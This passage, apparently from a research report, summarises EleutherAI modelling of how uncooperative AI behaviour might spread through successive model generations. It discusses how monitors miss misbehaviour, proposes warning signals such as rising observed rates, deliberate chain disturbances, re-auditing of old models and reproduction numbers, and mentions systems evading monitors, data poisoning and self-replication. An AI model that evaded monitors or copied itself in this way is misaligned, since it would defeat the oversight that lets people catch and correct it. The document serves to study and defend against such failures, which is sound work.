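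A sudden deterioration would be easier to see than a slow one. New uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of evading monitors, so EleutherAI expects a "hump" in observed misbehaviour before the monitors lose effectiveness. Suppose monitors catch 10% of misbehaviour and the true rate jumps from 5% to 25%. The observed rate would then rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, a fivefold increase that would be hard to miss. This prediction comes from the model and would fail if the new systems could evade monitors from the start.

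### What observed misbehaviour can reveal

EleutherAI also tested whether the level of observed misbehaviour, rather than its fluctuations, could separate good futures from bad ones. It used 900 runs with randomly drawn parameters, of which, as before, about 35% ended well, meaning that the uncooperative share finally stayed below 10%. EleutherAI then checked whether observed misbehaviour was above today's level of about 2.5% at two points:

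| When the reading is taken | Runs ending well if at or below today's level | Runs ending well if above it |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

These figures imply error rates comparable to those in Boettiger and Hastings' results. When AI labour equals human labour, only about a fifth of all runs have a reading at or below today's level. An alarm that goes off above that level would catch almost 90% of the bad runs, but it would also go off in about two thirds of the good ones. When AI labour is five times human labour, the same alarm would catch slightly more of the bad runs and go off in about half of the good ones.

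The better reading comes about a year later, if AI labour doubles every five months. By then, the fastest failures have already passed 20%.

A good record never proves that a path is safe. For every run that ended well, EleutherAI found one that ended badly with an observed misbehaviour rate that stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. Warning signs can be more conclusive. By the time AI labour equalled human labour, a third of the runs had misbehaviour rates more than one percentage point away from that of every good run, and more runs diverged this way later. EleutherAI therefore recommends that companies and governments prepare to respond quickly and forcefully to warning signs.

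Collecting enough data for such a reading would not be difficult. A representative sample of about 1,000 tasks could distinguish an observed rate of 2.5% from one of 3.5%. Keeping the audit comparable over several years would be much harder. The percentages in the table also depend on EleutherAI's uncertain parameter ranges. They measure how informative the reading is within the model and are not real-world probabilities.

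In the model, an upward bend in the observed rate is a possible warning sign. At the central estimate of leakage, accidental misbehaviour would level off at about 5% of AI labour if uncooperative systems did not reproduce themselves. The share can pass 10% only if uncooperative behaviour compounds from one generation to the next, which would normally bend the observed trend upwards. However, EleutherAI expects some bend even on good paths if safety effort stays the same, so only a large bend would be decisive.

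### Disturbing a chain on purpose

Researchers could also disturb a chain deliberately, using a one-generation version of the two-chain comparison described earlier. They would add a known amount of error to a copy of a model, then train one successor from the original and another from the copy. If the added error is 0.20 and the successors' errors differ by 0.18, the multiplier is about 0.90.

This takes far less data than passive observation. If each generation has a typical random error of 0.02, one pair of models gives an estimate of the multiplier with a standard error of 0.14. Thirteen pairs reduce the standard error to 0.04, which would take about 160 generations of passive observation. The pairs can also be trained at the same time, so the estimate could be ready after a single round of training.

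Comparing disturbances in both directions could reveal how far away the edge of the basin is. In the curved map at u = 0.05, an extra error of 0.20 above the resting point shrinks to 0.186 after one generation, whereas a model that starts 0.20 below the resting point ends up 0.174 below it. Recovery from above is slower because the AI overseers are less reliable at higher levels of error. The difference between the two results gives k = 0.15, and the distance to the edge is

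(1 − m)/k = 0.10/0.15 = 0.67

This is the correct distance, and it was found without any chain coming near the edge. But the difference is small, so detecting it at two standard errors would take about 45 pairs in each direction. The formula also assumes that the real map has the same shape as this one. If correction failed suddenly at some higher level of error, small disturbances would not show it.

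No published study appears to have timed the recovery of AI values in this way. Zhang's attempts to repair collapsing language models came closest, but they measured text quality. The method's main advantage is that researchers could find a threshold before a real chain reached it, by using less human input than any developer currently does. Its main weakness is that they would have to use small models and faults they already know how to measure, so the results might not apply to frontier models, hidden faults or a larger capability gap. A full-sized version would be expensive, and adding faults to models that a company intends to build on would be reckless.

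### Auditing old models with new tools

EleutherAI proposes keeping old models and auditing them again as tools improve. An old model does not change, so it cannot learn to evade new monitors. Its measured misbehaviour should rise with each better audit and then level off as the audits approach complete coverage. For example, if a model's measured rate was 2.5% at release, and later audits of the same kind of work found 3.8%, 4.7%, 4.9% and 5.0%, the true rate was probably about 5%, and the original audit detected only about half of the misbehaviour.

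Such figures would show whether a falling rate of observed misbehaviour was a real improvement or the result of weaker monitoring. They would also improve estimates of leakage, which depend on how much monitors miss.

Some evidence supports the first half of the pattern. When EleutherAI compared successive Anthropic reports, individual models' misalignment scores tended to rise in newer audits. But the AI models that judged the results also changed, so stricter judges could explain part of the increase. The scores have not levelled off yet, so nobody can infer the true rate from them.

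Even a level result could mislead, because auditors might stop finding new faults either when they have found nearly all of them or when their tools have stopped improving. New audits may also test old models in situations the models never faced in use, so the comparison requires a representative sample of the models' original work. EleutherAI recommends that developers preserve models, audit tools and working environments for this purpose, though developers cannot easily preserve the web pages that an agent searched.

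The most serious limitation of re-auditing is the delay. In EleutherAI's central run, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour. If a model's audits took two years to level off, the true misbehaviour rate at the point of equal labour would become known only after the share had passed 10%. Re-auditing is therefore better for calibrating other warning systems than for giving a warning itself. The policy mentioned earlier, of building new models with older, better-proven ones, would in effect shorten the delay.

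### Estimating how behaviours reproduce

In epidemiology, a reproduction number is the average number of new infections each infected person causes. EleutherAI suggests estimating a similar number for uncooperative behaviours, covering every route by which they spread. A behaviour might pass to a successor through training data, enter through deliberate data poisoning, spread because people find it useful, or persist because an AI system copies itself.

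This number could give the earliest warning, because it can exceed a critical value while uncooperative behaviour is still rare. It also matters greatly in EleutherAI's model, where, as calculated earlier, an advantage of about 4% for uncooperative systems is enough to remove the stable state.

Measuring such a small advantage would be difficult. Suppose researchers could trace each instance of a behaviour to its successors, and each instance had one successor on average, with only random variation around that average. They would need to trace about 2,500 instances to detect a 4% difference at two standard errors, and more if a few instances produced most of the successors, as in some epidemics.

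The number may also have no single value, because it depends on the setting in which the AI systems work and on the most effective strategy that any of them has found. A test that misses this strategy will underestimate the number. According to EleutherAI, independent evaluators agree that frontier models cannot yet replicate autonomously in the wild. That limits one route but is little evidence about inheritance through training, which does not require this ability.

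Laboratory simulations could reveal a dangerous strategy before it appears in the real world, because researchers can reward models for finding one. But the strategy may look more or less effective in a simulation than it would be in practice. Tracing real failures to their causes avoids this problem, but researchers must wait for the failures to happen, and by then the behaviour may have passed to later models.
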